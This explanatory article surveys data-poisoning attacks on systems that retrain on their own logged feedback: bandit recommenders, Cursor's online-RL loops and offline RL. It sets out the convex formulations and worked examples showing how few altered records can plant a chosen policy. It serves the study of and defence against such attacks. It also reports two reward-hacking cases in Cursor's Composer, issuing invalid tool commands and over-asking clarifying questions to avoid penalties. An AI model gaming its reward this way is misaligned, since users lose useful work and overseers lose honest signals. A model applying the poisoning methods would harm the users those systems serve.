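# Data poisoning of systems that retrain on their own logged feedback

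## The retraining cycle and the attacker's access to it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes a machine-learning system's training records or adds false ones, so that the trained system behaves differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known example to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. For about a decade afterwards, research dealt mostly with classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of labelled examples.

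Many deployed systems, such as news sites, advertising services and coding assistants, choose what to show people, record the responses, and train their next version on those records. Anyone who can alter the records or supply false responses has some influence over what the next version does, without touching its code.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that later papers have reused. A news website shows each visitor the article from its pool that its software rates as most likely to interest them. The selection rule stays the same all day while the site records who visited, which article they saw and whether they clicked. At night the site recomputes the rule from the accumulated records. An attacker gets into the back end before this happens and changes some of the recorded clicks. The site trains on the altered records without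 anyone noticing, and the next day it shows the attacker's chosen article to the attacker's chosen readers. Ma and colleagues suggest users from certain political bases as a possible target.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its choices. The *policy* is the site's selection rule. An *action* is an article the site could show, which many papers call an "arm". The *context* is what the site knows about the visitor, such as age, location and past reading, stored as a list of numbers. The *reward* is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The *logged feedback* consists of the stored records of context, action and reward. A *retraining cycle* is one round of serving, logging, training and release. A *contextual bandit* is a learner that sees a context, picks one action and observes only that action's reward.

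A textbook bandit updates after every visitor, but Ma and colleagues note that working systems often update in batches, either several times an hour or at night when fewer people visit, and follow a fixed policy between updates. The overnight attack depends on the interval between updates.

### Neighbouring kinds of attack

A spam filter learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and it can use each label to calculate how every possible answer would have scored. The news site learns less from each visit. With 20 articles in the pool, it sees only whether the reader clicked on the one shown, and it cannot repeat the visit with a different article. Even a large log can therefore contain few records about a particular article and a particular kind of reader, which helps an attacker have a large effect by changing a few of them.

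The policy also determines which records the site will have tomorrow. Suppose articles A and B were each shown 1,000 times, and A drew 40 clicks and B drew 50. An attacker who erases 15 of B's clicks puts A ahead, 40 to 35. The next day the site mostly shows A, so it is slow to collect the data on B that would correct the mistake. The opposite error is easier to undo. If the attacker has made a dull article look attractive, the site shows it to thousands of readers, and the next log records that most of them ignored it. Bandit algorithms also set aside some showings for actions about which they have little data. This practice, known as exploration, limits how long a good article can stay underrated.

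Poisoning also differs from what Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and tampers with an input at the moment of use. A visitor who falsified their own profile to get a different article would be doing roughly this. The policy and what other readers see would stay the same, whereas a poisoned policy affects every reader whose context resembles the target for as long as the site uses it, even when the attacker is absent. The distinction is somewhat less clear in a system that retrains on its own traffic, because the falsified visit also goes into the log.

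Some learners have no nightly batch. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) compares attacks on learners with and without a batch, using the simplest kind of bandit, which ignores context and only has to find the action with the highest average reward. In the offline model, a buffer collects the actions and rewards of a whole batch. The attacker changes rewards in the buffer once the batch is complete, and the learner then updates on the result. In the online model, the attacker sees each action as the learner takes it and alters the reward before it reaches the learner.

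An attacker who edits a stored log can see all the rewards before changing any of them, and can compute the smallest set of changes for the whole batch. An attacker who works step by step must commit to each change without knowing later rewards, and must keep access to the channel throughout. Even so, Liu and Shroff constructed an online attack that works against any bandit algorithm that would otherwise converge on the best action, and the attacker does not need to know which algorithm it is. The learner takes the target action in a share of rounds that does not shrink as the run goes on, while the total size of the changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would roughly double that total.

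That result depends on the attacker seeing the learner's action before corrupting the reward. Liu and Shroff contrast it with work in which the attacker must decide how to corrupt every action's reward before the learner chooses. Researchers have found a robust bandit algorithm for that setting. An intruder with access to the stored log is in the more favourable position, because the log records what the policy chose.

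*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, 2018), an early study of the step-by-step attack, names two places where an attacker could tamper with the data. One is where the system joins a reward to the action that earned it, and the other is where it sends the joined records to another module that updates the policy. On a site that retrains overnight, records may wait for hours before they reach that module.

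### The threat model

The harm an attacker can do depends on their access, goal, budget, timing within the retraining cycle and knowledge of the learner. NIST's taxonomy similarly classifies attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Studies differ most in the access they give the attacker. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the log. Their attacker changes only rewards, but they point out that the same access could allow someone to alter contexts and to add or delete whole records. A weaker attacker has only a user account. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives the example of customers whose fake product reviews cause the system to make wrong recommendations. On the news site, a fake reader can click only on what the policy shows, and each false response requires a visit, whereas an intruder can change thousands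 of entries at once. NIST's category of "training data control" covers both kinds of access, since it includes inserting and modifying training samples.

In the documented incidents, the attackers acted as users of the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe three. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down after users corrupted its behaviour in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's Gmail spam filter to let other malicious mail through. Attackers also submitted near-copies of a family of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify that family. All three incidents depended on the system updating on new input, and the bad data came in through the same channel as everyone else's. Vassilev and colleagues add that poisoning is hard in practice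 because it requires control over training. The intruder who rewrites the log is therefore closer to a worst case than to any recorded attack, though a dishonest employee or a compromised data pipeline could give someone that access.

An attacker can also poison data that comes from sensors rather than people. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the running plant, because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during the training period, so that the detector later misses a real attack.

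In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has little or nothing beyond the ability to use the system. "Gray-box" attacks fall in between. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the algorithm and all the historical data. This is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge in general, as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Attackers may also need less knowledge than this. Liu and Shroff's online attack works without any knowledge of the algorithm. Their offline attack targets ε-greedy, a learner that usually takes the action with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random, and it works without knowing how often the random picks occur. These results are for simple learners, but they give little reason to rely on keeping the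 training method secret.

The attacker's goals fall into classes for which NIST has names and identifiers:

| Goal | What it would mean on the news site | NIST class |
|---|---|---|
| A target action in a target situation | One kind of reader sees the attacker's article | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) |
| General damage | Recommendations get worse for everybody | Availability poisoning by altered data (NISTAML.013) |
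| A backdoor: behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | The attacker's article appears whenever a visitor's profile contains a certain unusual combination | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |

The overnight attack belongs in the top row. It can also change which articles some readers outside the target see, so the goal describes the attacker's intention better than the outcome. A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to plant the trigger in the training data and then be able to produce it in the input at the time of use. An attacker may also want to control the system's behaviour across many situations. The complete behaviour the attacker intends is called the *target policy*.

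Vassilev and colleagues observe in their taxonomy that targeted poisoning is straightforward when the attacker controls the labels of the training examples, because a few mislabeled examples are enough. Researchers therefore mostly study the harder case, in which the attacker controls the examples and someone else assigns the labels. In a click log, the reward serves as the label and users supply it, so every user of a self-retraining system controls the labels on their own records, an ability that a cautious researcher of classifiers would not assume an attacker has. Users have the same control over chatbots' training labels when the chatbots learn from human ratings, and the taxonomy lists such ratings among the possible routes for poisoning a language model.

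Randomness in the policy limits how often an attacker can get the target article shown. If an ε-greedy site has 20 articles and picks one at random 5% of the time, the target article can appear at most 95.25% of the time, which is all of the non-random choices (95%) plus one in 20 of the random ones (0.25%).

The *poisoning budget* is the limit on the attacker's changes. Researchers measure it by either the number of altered records or the total size of the alterations. Ma and colleagues, like Liu and Shroff, instead require the attack to succeed and look for the smallest change that achieves it, reasoning that small changes are harder to detect. Ma and colleagues needed to flip between 9 and 82 click records, depending on the target reader, in a log of 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page. An attacker already inside the database can make 82 edits almost as easily as 9, but one working through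 user accounts needs a plausible interaction for each record, with the right kind of profile and the right article on the screen.

When an attacker can act depends on their access. A fake user acts while the site is serving, and an intruder acts after the records are logged and before training begins. A shorter retraining cycle gives the intruder less time, but it also gives the operator less time to inspect the log and brings a fake user's clicks into the policy sooner. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a faster cycle is safer.

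### Cursor's loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has applied the retraining cycle to language models and published accounts of how it works. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the loop behind Tab, the editor's autocomplete, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject what Tab suggests, and the company turns that response into a number. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

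0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training favours showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

By the same arithmetic, a well-trained model should withhold a kind of suggestion that users accept 20% of the time. Adding 67 false acceptances to 1,000 genuine responses would raise the recorded rate just past 25%, and training would then favour showing the suggestion. This is only an illustration, since the real reward is more complicated and Jain reports no such attack. With traffic on this scale, an attacker would also have to find a small part of it where 1,000 responses is a lot.

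Cursor has reason to keep the loop short because its training method, policy gradient, needs data from the current model. The method makes actions that earned high reward more likely and actions that earned low reward less likely, but its estimate of how to adjust the model is valid only if that model produced the actions. After each update, the existing records come from the previous version, so the company has to release the new version to users to collect fresh ones. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Jain called the approach unusual, saying that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

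By March 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, a model that edits code and can read files and run terminal commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the steps. Software in the editor turns users' behaviour into signals. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from interactions with the current version and convert them into rewards. The company uses these to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. The process takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

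The company measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the improvement was. The results are also for an older model. The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that Composer 2.5 came out that May, months after Composer 2.

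Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which training pushed Composer towards behaviour that earned a good reward, or avoided a bad one, without helping the user. Neither was an attack, since nobody altered the log or sent false responses. The fault lay in how the company had defined the reward.

In one case, the company filtered out records in which Composer tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, but produced an invalid command. On tasks Composer was likely to fail, an invalid command therefore avoided the penalty that a failed attempt with valid commands would have received, and training made invalid commands more common on those tasks. The company fixed this by keeping the records and counting them as negative examples.

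In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a response with no edits could not lose reward for bad code. Composer began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions. Some clarification is desirable when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favoring more questions. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

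Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide a check that simulated training lacks, because a flaw that passes a benchmark is less likely to be tolerated by people trying to get work done. This is plausible when users respond honestly and the reward captures what they want, but a poisoner's dishonest responses corrupt the signal that is supposed to expose the problem. The drop in editing was also visible in an aggregate chart, whereas an attacker targeting one action in one kind of situation could leave the aggregate almost unchanged.

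## Altering click records so a recommender shows a chosen article

Suppose a news site ranks its articles by average clicks per display and shows every visitor the same ranking. The attacker's article has 3 clicks from 100 displays, an average of 0.03, and the leading article has 49 clicks from 1,000 displays, an average of 0.049. If the attacker changes two of the target article's records from no-click to click, its average rises to 0.05 and it moves into first place. To lower the leader's average below 0.03 instead, the attacker would have to change 20 of its records from click to no-click, because each record counts for a tenth as much in an average over 1,000 displays. The attacker would also have to lower the average of any other article above 0.03.

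Choosing which click records to alter is harder when the site uses information about its readers to recommend articles, because clicks from one kind of reader may be little help in predicting what another kind will click. Ma and colleagues found a way to choose the records in this case.

### How the recommender scores an article

Their attack works on a family of learners that includes LinUCB. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested LinUCB on data from Yahoo's front page. A learner in this family represents each reader as a list of numbers, *x*, and each article *a* has a matching list of weights, θₐ. The learner models the expected reward from showing the article to the reader as xᵀθₐ, the sum of the reader's numbers after each is multiplied by its corresponding weight.

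The learner estimates the weights from the article's own records. Let Xₐ be a table with one row for each time the site displayed the article, containing that reader's numbers, and let yₐ be the list of rewards. A method called ridge regression then gives the estimate

θ̂ₐ = Vₐ⁻¹Xₐᵀyₐ, where Vₐ = XₐᵀXₐ + λI.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the operator chooses. The estimated weights minimize the error in fitting the logged rewards plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the estimate close to zero for an article with few records.

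The learner adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward and shows the article with the highest total:

score of article *a* for reader *x* = xᵀθ̂ₐ + αₐ√(xᵀVₐ⁻¹x).

The square root is large when few of the article's past readers resembled *x*, and it shrinks as the log gains more such readers. The multiplier αₐ determines how much the learner favours articles with little relevant data.

If every reader is described by the same single number, 1, an article with *m* displays has an estimated reward of clicks/(m + λ) and a bonus of αₐ/√(m + λ). The opening example then gives almost the same result. With λ = 1, two extra clicks in 100 displays raise the score by 2/101, slightly less than 0.02, and leave the bonus unchanged.

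### The smallest change that works

The attacker chooses a target reader x₀ and a target article *t*, and adds a list of changes Δₐ to each article's logged rewards. The aim is to

minimise Σₐ‖Δₐ‖²

subject to: score of *t* for x₀ ≥ ε + score of *a* for x₀, for every other article *a*,

where the learner computes the scores from the altered rewards yₐ + Δₐ. The first line adds up the squares of all the changes. The number ε is a small margin, which Ma and colleagues set at 0.001. If the attacker only required the target to be ahead by some amount, however tiny, there would be no smallest change, because it would always be possible to shave the lead a little further.

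This problem is easy to solve because the rewards affect the scores linearly, so doubling a change doubles its effect. The bonus depends on which readers saw the article, and changing the rewards does not alter it. Each constraint is therefore linear in the changes, and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, which makes the problem a convex quadratic program. Any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it.

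Some further algebra shows which records the attacker should change. An article's estimated reward for the target reader is a weighted sum of its logged rewards, in which record *i* has the weight

wᵢ = xᵢᵀVₐ⁻¹x₀.

The weight wᵢ is, roughly, large and positive if reader *i* resembles the target reader, close to zero if they have little in common, and negative if they are opposites. To move the estimate by *u* with the smallest sum of squared changes, an attacker adds uwᵢ/Σwⱼ² to each reward, which makes that sum u²/Σwⱼ². Each change is proportional to the record's weight, so the largest changes fall on readers who resemble the target.

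Ma and colleagues' plots of a single attack show this pattern. To push down a leading article, the attacker lowered the article's rewards from readers similar to the target and raised those from the most dissimilar readers. This works because in a linear model, evidence that one reader likes an article counts as evidence that the opposite reader dislikes it.

Measuring the attack by the sum of its squared changes favours many slight changes over a few large ones. In the opening example, the attacker could add 0.02 to each of the target's 100 rewards instead of flipping two of them. The average would rise by the same amount, but the sum of squares would be only 0.04, compared with 2 for the flips. The attacker can make such slight changes when the reward is a quantity like the time a reader spends on a page, but not when it is a click, which is recorded as either 0 or 1.

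### The synthetic test

Ma and colleagues first tried the attack on artificial data, in which rewards could take any value. They described each reader with ten numbers. In each of 100 trials, they generated 5 new articles, a new log of 1,000 records and a new target reader, and chose the article with the lowest score for that reader as the target. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials.

They describe one trial in detail:

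| Article | 1 | 2 (target) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.204 | 0.097 | 0.959 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| Score after the attack | 0.204 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.604 |

The target finished exactly one margin ahead of articles 3 and 5. The attacker didn't change the scores of articles 1 and 4, which were already low enough. The target's score changed the most, rising by 0.508, while article 3's fell by 0.355 and article 5's by 0.214. This makes sense because raising the target's score helps it against both rivals at once, not just one.

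To measure the size of an attack, Ma and colleagues use what they call the poisoning effort ratio. It treats all the changes as one long vector and divides the length of that vector by the length of the vector of original rewards:

√(Σₐ‖Δₐ‖²) / √(Σₐ‖yₐ‖²).

The median ratio over the 100 trials was 0.26. The ratio compares the sizes of two vectors and does not count records, so Ma and colleagues misread it when they conclude that the attacker needs to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, Ma's 2021 doctoral dissertation, repeats the error. Lowering every reward in a log by 26% would give a ratio of 0.26, even though all the records had changed. If all the rewards were the same size, setting about 7% of them to zero would give the same ratio, since 0.26² is about 0.07. In this test the attacker probably changed nearly every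 record of the articles involved, most of them very slightly, because hardly any record has a weight of exactly zero.

The test therefore shows that the attack works reliably on this kind of learner with changes of moderate total size. It gives little indication of how many records an attacker would have to edit.

### The Yahoo test

The second test, which does give such a count, used real clicks from the panel on Yahoo's front page that featured one news story at a time. The attack needs a fixed set of articles, so Ma and colleagues used a period of just over three hours on the morning of 1 May 2009, when the same 20 articles stayed in the pool.

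Six numbers described each reader. Li and colleagues derived such numbers by reducing more than 1,000 facts about each user to degrees of membership in five groups, then adding a constant 1. Many people shared the same six numbers, so a "target reader" in this test is a type of reader and may represent thousands of visits.

The paper's data counts do not add up. Ma and colleagues report 243,667 visits in the period, of which they used the first 8,000 as the log to poison and "the remaining" 163,667 for testing. That leaves 72,000 visits unexplained. A log of 80,000 records would make the total correct, but the percentages in the results fit a log of 8,000. Ma's dissertation gives the same figures. The number of flipped records would be the same either way, but their share of the log would be a tenth as large if the log had 80,000 records.

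A click is either 0 or 1, so searching directly for the smallest set of flips is a combinatorial problem that quickly becomes impractical. Ma and colleagues instead let each altered reward take any value from 0 to 1, which keeps the problem convex, and rounded the solution afterwards. They tried 10,000 cut-off values, each time turning altered rewards above the cut-off into clicks and the rest into no-clicks, then checking whether the learner would still choose the target article. They kept the cut-off that worked with the fewest flips, though this method may miss a smaller set.

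The target was again the article with the lowest score for the reader in question. The attack succeeded for all three readers they tried:

| Target reader | Visits by such readers in the test data | Rewards flipped | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common type | 5,508 | 82 | 0.572 |
| Middling type | 106 | 9 | 0.189 |
| Rarest type | 1 | 19 | 0.275 |

The flips amounted to 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the 8,000 records. The effort ratios look large beside these percentages because most visits end without a click. When every reward is 0 or 1, the ratio is the square root of flips divided by genuine clicks. Solving for genuine clicks in each of the table's three rows gives about 251 in the whole log, so the 82 false clicks equalled about a third of the number of genuine clicks.

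The flips were also all on one article. Li and colleagues report that in the Yahoo data they collected that month, the site chose the featured article at random. If the same was true of this log, each article had about 400 displays and, on average, 12 or 13 clicks. Adding 82 clicks would raise an article's click rate by about 20 percentage points, when the average was about 3%. An operator who looked at a chart of click rates by article would probably notice. Nine extra clicks would add only about 2 points, which the operator could easily mistake for the article doing well that morning. Three target readers are too few to show which case is more typical, and the number of flips did not simply rise or fall with how common each type of reader was.

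In all three attacks, every flip turned a no-click on the target article into a click, and the other 19 articles' records were unchanged. The synthetic attack also lowered rivals' estimates. The three attacks did not, probably because the rivals' click rates were around 3% and their estimates could not fall much further. Rounding also made rivals harder to lower. The best cut-offs were between 0.04 and 0.19, so a small increase was enough to turn a no-click on the target into a click, but removing a rival's click required lowering its value from 1 to below the cut-off.

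The test also simplifies the timing. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a system that Yahoo was running on the same panel that November. That system updated its click-rate estimates every five minutes rather than overnight.

### When no change to the rewards is enough

Ma and colleagues also proved exactly when their attack is impossible. It fails for a target reader x₀ if and only if there is a rival article *a* that meets both of these conditions:

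1. Xₜx₀ = 0 and Xₐx₀ = 0. In geometric terms, the target reader is at right angles to every logged reader of the target article and of the rival.
2. αₜ√(x₀ᵀVₜ⁻¹x₀) < ε + αₐ√(x₀ᵀVₐ⁻¹x₀). The target's exploration bonus does not beat the rival's by the required margin.

Under the first condition, the log contains no information about how this reader would respond to either article. Every record has a weight of zero, so both estimated rewards are zero whatever clicks the attacker writes in. The articles' scores then consist only of their bonuses, which the attacker cannot change by editing rewards. If even one of the target article's records has a nonzero weight, the attacker can change that record's reward until the target beats every rival. If only the rival's records have nonzero weights, the attacker can edit their rewards to lower the rival's score.

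In this situation, each bonus equals αₐ‖x₀‖/√λ, so the comparison depends only on the multipliers αₐ. In LinUCB the multiplier is the same for every article, so the bonuses tie and the target cannot get ahead. In OFUL, the learner that Ma and colleagues attacked, the multiplier grows with the article's data, which favours a rival with a longer log.

Collecting more data therefore makes more readers attackable. Ma and colleagues give an example in which three numbers describe each reader and the target article has a single record, from the reader (2, 0, 0). That record provides no information about readers whose first number is 0. After they added one record for a rival article and one for the target, the set of readers the attacker could not reach shrank to a short line segment. They point out that logs in practice are usually large enough for the attacker to target essentially anyone.

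On Yahoo's data the protection would be even weaker. Each reader's description contains a constant 1 and five group memberships that are never negative, so no two readers' descriptions can be at right angles. A single logged display of the target article therefore rules out the first condition for every reader.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can enter any number as a reward. With clicks, the attacker can at most record a click on every display of the target and none on any rival, and the theorem does not guarantee that this will be enough. It also does not cover how many edits an attack needs. A longer log makes more attacks possible, but each one may need more edits, so collecting more data gives an operator some protection but not immunity. In the opening example, an article with 1,000 displays would need 20 false clicks to gain what two gave an article with 100.

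The theorem also depends on each article having its own list of weights, so that false clicks on one article leave the estimates for the others unchanged. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies learners in which all articles share one list of weights and differ only in their descriptions. It shows that some articles cannot be promoted over a long run with few false clicks. In one example, the target article's description is (0, 1), its rivals' are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the target's true expected reward is 1. If the site shows the target nearly all the time, genuine responses keep its estimate close to 1, which fixes the second shared weight at about 1. If the first weight is *w*, the rivals' estimates are then about 2 + *w* and 2 − *w*. At least one of these is about 2 or more whatever the value of *w*, so the target cannot keep the highest estimate.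 If the rival with description (−1, 2) is removed, the attack becomes possible again, because the attacker can make *w* negative enough to push the remaining rival's estimate below the target's.

This protection applies only against an attacker who has to keep the target on top indefinitely with total tampering that becomes negligible compared with the length of the run. An intruder who rewrites a single night's log can change the target's own rewards too. Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid model in which articles share some weights and have others of their own, and a site that used it would fall somewhere between the two cases.

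Shared weights offer less protection when there are many of them. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) examines a system that uses a bandit to find the best of several image generators. A separate reward model scores the logged images, and the attacker changes that model's weights but not the log. For a linear reward model, the smallest change that works is again the solution to a quadratic program. With *K* generators and *T* rounds, the attacker can force any sequence of choices if the reward model has more than (T − K)(K − 1) weights and the images vary in every direction. Under further assumptions, the size of the change needed shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of weights. In the paper's experiments, calculated changes succeeded almost every time, while random ones had little effect.

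### Recommenders that ignore the reader

In their offline attack, Liu and Shroff applied the same approach to three common learners that keep only an average reward for each article. They looked for the smallest squared change to the click records that would make the learner choose the target article next.

Against ε-greedy, the attacker has to lift the target's average above every other by a margin, as in the opening example. UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each article a score of

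average reward + 3σ√(log *t* / *N*),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, *t* is the number of the current round and *N* is how often the learner has shown the article. False rewards change the average and leave the bonus alone, so both attacks are quadratic programs with linear constraints. A solution always exists, because with no reader descriptions to consider the attacker can move any article's average freely.

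Thompson sampling draws a random number for each article from a bell curve around that article's average, and it shows the article with the highest draw. The curve is narrower for articles with more records. Because the draws are random, no attacker can be certain of the outcome, so Liu and Shroff require the target to win with a probability of at least 95%. The exact probability is awkward to compute, so they add up each rival's separate chance of beating the target and keep the sum below 5%, which is slightly stricter than necessary. As long as the target has the best average, this constraint is convex and the problem remains easy to solve. A solution always exists here too, despite the random draws.

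Liu and Shroff tested the attacks in 1,000 simulated trials, each with five articles and a log of 1,000 records. The target's true average reward was 0, and the others' averages were between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The effort ratio stayed below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

These ratios are well below the median of 0.26 in Ma and colleagues' synthetic test, probably because the logs were collected differently. Liu and Shroff let each learner collect its own log, and a good learner rarely shows its worst article. The target's average therefore rested on few records, so small changes overall could shift it. For example, if the target had 10 of the 1,000 records and its average had to rise by 0.8, the squared changes would total 6.4. The squares of the original rewards might total about 640, and the square root of 6.4/640 gives a ratio of 10%. Ma and colleagues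 generated their log with a rule that only mildly favoured the better articles, so the target had many more records. UCB probably needed the smallest changes because its bonus for a neglected article keeps growing until the article is shown again, so the scores never get very far apart.

A system that has learned well may be especially easy to mislead about the options it has rejected, because it has stopped collecting evidence on them.

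Liu and Shroff's attacker can record any number as a reward, which would often be impossible in practice. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) criticises earlier work for this and for assuming that attackers can alter genuine users' data. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, studies an attacker who can only add fake records to the log before the learner is deployed. Each fake reward must be valid, such as a click or a rating from one to five stars. The learner then keeps updating on genuine responses, and the attacker wants it to choose the target in every later round.

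Zeng and colleagues calculated the minimum number of fake records needed to attack UCB when the target's true average reward is close to the minimum reward. For *K* articles and *T* rounds, this number grows in proportion to T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). About two thirds of the fake records must be favourable ones for the target, and the rest unfavourable ones for its rivals. The split follows from a trade-off. Keeping the target's average ρ above the minimum reward, while genuine responses lower it, takes a number of fake records proportional to ρ. Keeping the rivals below that level takes a number proportional to 1/ρ². The total is smallest when the first number is twice the second.

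They tested the attack on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting four stars or more as a success. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 successes in 669 ratings. UCB chose it in every round after the attack, in every repetition. However, the attack requires many fake ratings. For ten films and a million rounds, their formula gives about 124,000, or roughly one for every seven genuine ratings. Ma and colleagues' attacker needed at most 82 edits, but had to control the policy only until the next update.

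The MovieLens test also started from a log with only five genuine ratings per film. Zeng and colleagues note that a longer log would make the averages harder to shift but would also shrink the exploration bonuses. They leave open how a longer log would change the amount of alteration an attacker needs.

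## Altering logged rewards to plant a policy of many steps

A news site's choice of article has little effect on who visits next, so an attacker can plan for one kind of reader at a time. But when a robot crosses a warehouse, each turn affects which junctions it reaches next, and a turn that brings no immediate reward may lead to a large one ten moves later. An attacker can therefore change the robot's first turn by altering a reward it logged at the far end of the building.

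### States, discounts and Q values

The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

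The *Q value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the system can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q value in every state.

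In *offline reinforcement learning*, a system learns such a policy from a fixed log, without trying new actions during training. Each record in the log contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

### The attacker's problem

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extended the attack on the news recommender to logs of this kind. Its main victim is a "tabular" learner, which keeps a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. The learner first estimates the environment by averaging the logged rewards for each combination and counting which states came next. It then works out the policy that would be best if those estimates were right. As before, the attacker knows the log and the learner's method and changes only the rewards, which can take any value.

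The attacker's aim is to

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to: the target policy is the only best policy in the environment that the learner estimates from r,

where r⁰ is the list of original rewards and r is the altered list. The double bars stand for the size of the change, usually the square root of the sum of squares. The problem has two levels, because the learner's search for the best policy sits inside the attacker's search for the smallest change. Problems of this form are often hard, since the attacker might have to redo the learner's calculation for every change they consider.

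This one turns out to be easy, for two reasons. The estimated transition probabilities don't depend on the rewards, so the attacker can compute them once from the clean log. The formula for Q also contains a maximum over next actions, which would normally make the problem non-linear, but the attacker already knows which action has to come out best in each state. Writing π†(s) for the target action in state s, the attacker can replace the maximum and require that

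Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every state and action,

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state and every other action.

The hats mark the learner's estimates, and ε is again a small margin. Every constraint is now linear, so the problem is convex, as it was for the recommender.

### A two-state example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the attack with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". In either state, staying gives a reward of 1 and moving gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the log has one record of each action in each state. The best policy is to stay forever, which is worth 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

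The attacker wants the system to move at every step, with a margin of 1. Suppose they lower each "stay" reward by *x* and raise each "move" reward by *y*. The two states are mirror images, so the future is worth the same whichever action the system takes, and only the immediate rewards affect the comparison. The margin requires *y* − (1 − *x*) ≥ 1, or *x* + *y* ≥ 2. The smallest squared change that satisfies this is *x* = *y* = 1, which swaps the two rewards:

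| Action (in either state) | Reward before | Q value before | Reward after | Q value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

All four rewards change by 1, so the combined change has a size of √4 = 2. By the same algebra, a margin of ε requires a change of size 1 + ε, so the margin accounts for half of the change here. The original rewards have a size of √2, or about 1.41, so the change is larger than the rewards themselves. The example therefore shows how the attack works, but not how small it can be.

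Ma and colleagues compare the attack with reward shaping, a legitimate technique in which engineers alter rewards to speed up learning. Shaping assigns a number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each reward. Along any path, the later states' numbers cancel out, so every action's Q value in state s shifts by −φ(s), and the best action doesn't change. In the example, Ma and colleagues set φ to 10 for both states, which lowers every reward by 1. Staying then earns 0 and moving earns −1. Staying is still the better action, and the learner reaches its final Q values after one round of calculation.

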